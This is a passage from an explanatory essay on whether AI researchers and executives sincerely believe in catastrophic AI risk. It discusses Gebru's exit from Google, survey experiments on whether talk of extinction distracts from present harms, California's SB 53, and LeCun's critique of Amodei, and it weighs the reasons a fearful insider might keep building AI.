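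These researchers agree with Hinton that companies understand harms and do too little about them, but they have different harms in mind. Some of the best evidence comes from Gebru, who was co-leading Google's ethical AI team in 2020 when the company told her to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove Google employees' names from it. She objected and set conditions for staying. Google then ended her employment, saying it had accepted her resignation, while she says it fired her. The paper covered bias, energy use and misleading text, so the case is evidence of how Google treated an insider's written warning about those risks, but not that anyone there feared extinction.

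Survey experiments provide decent evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from other concerns. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran the experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them more to begin with.

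The experiments tested ordinary readers, though, and lawmakers have less attention to spare. California's SB 53 protects staff who report catastrophic risks but does little for someone who reports a biased hiring tool. The critics have a point about such laws, but that isn't a reason to think the catastrophic risks are imaginary. A broader whistleblower law would serve both groups.

### Whether building AI proves disbelief

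The remaining argument is that people who keep working on AI can't really believe their work might kill their families, because no salary could tempt them to continue if they did. While he was still at Meta, LeCun made a version of this argument about Amodei. The Decoder quotes him as saying "He is a doomer, but he keeps working on 'AGI'". LeCun thought this meant Amodei was either "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt" or had a "huge superiority complex" and believed that only he could be trusted with such a powerful tool.

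That second possibility is a hostile description of Amodei's own defence, that the world is safer with a careful company in the lead. LeCun's argument therefore already includes a belief that would lead a frightened person to keep building. There are several others:

| What the person believes | Why they would keep building | Conduct that would distinguish them from a disbeliever |
|---|---|---|
| A less careful company would otherwise lead | Staying ahead seems to lower the risk | Giving up sales for safety, and backing rules that bind their own company too |
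| Leaving would change nothing | The risk stays the same and the salary is good | Joining a collective refusal if enough colleagues do |
| The benefits are worth the gamble | Delay costs lives too | Accepting any delay that cuts the risk cheaply |
| Only later systems are dangerous | Today's models are safe enough to build and study | Naming in advance the point at which they would stop |
| "10%" only means "nobody knows" | The number isn't a forecast to act on | Changing course as the evidence gets firmer |

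The argument about salaries is flawed. Money is useless to an engineer killed by AI, but an engineer facing a 10% risk has a 90% chance of living to spend it. If resigning would not noticeably change the odds, a selfish person who fully believed in the danger would stay, so staying may be shameful but does not show disbelief.

The argument from AI's benefits is stronger than it sounds. About 60 million people die each year. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, or roughly 13 years of deaths at the current rate. Someone who counted only people alive today, and believed that superintelligence would soon end disease and ageing but would take more than 13 years to make safe, could prefer to take that risk. A person can make this argument sincerely, though it assumes a miraculous technology, gives no weight to future generations, and leaves out the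 fact that nobody has asked the eight billion people whether they accept the risk.

The last row of the table describes the position closest to disbelief. Axios notes that inside a lab, a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Someone who uses the number that way isn't lying, but hasn't quite concluded that there is a 10% chance of disaster. Many of the academic researchers who gave 5% in surveys and then named misinformation as a bigger worry may be in a similar position.

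The Associated Press points out that the leading AI start-ups could in theory slow down at any time. They mostly haven't, which shows that they want something else more. It doesn't show whether they want to make money, have a safer company win the race, or cure cancer.

Some evidence also points to fear that insiders have little reason to fake. Forlini cites a Financial Times report from September 2026 that some staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm. The report doesn't show how many did so, and the harm they feared may not have been extinction. LeCun sees such distress as a symptom of paranoia, but if he is right, these staff still believe in the danger. By October 2026 he was calling Amodei deluded, accusing him of bad judgement where he had earlier accused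 him of bad faith.
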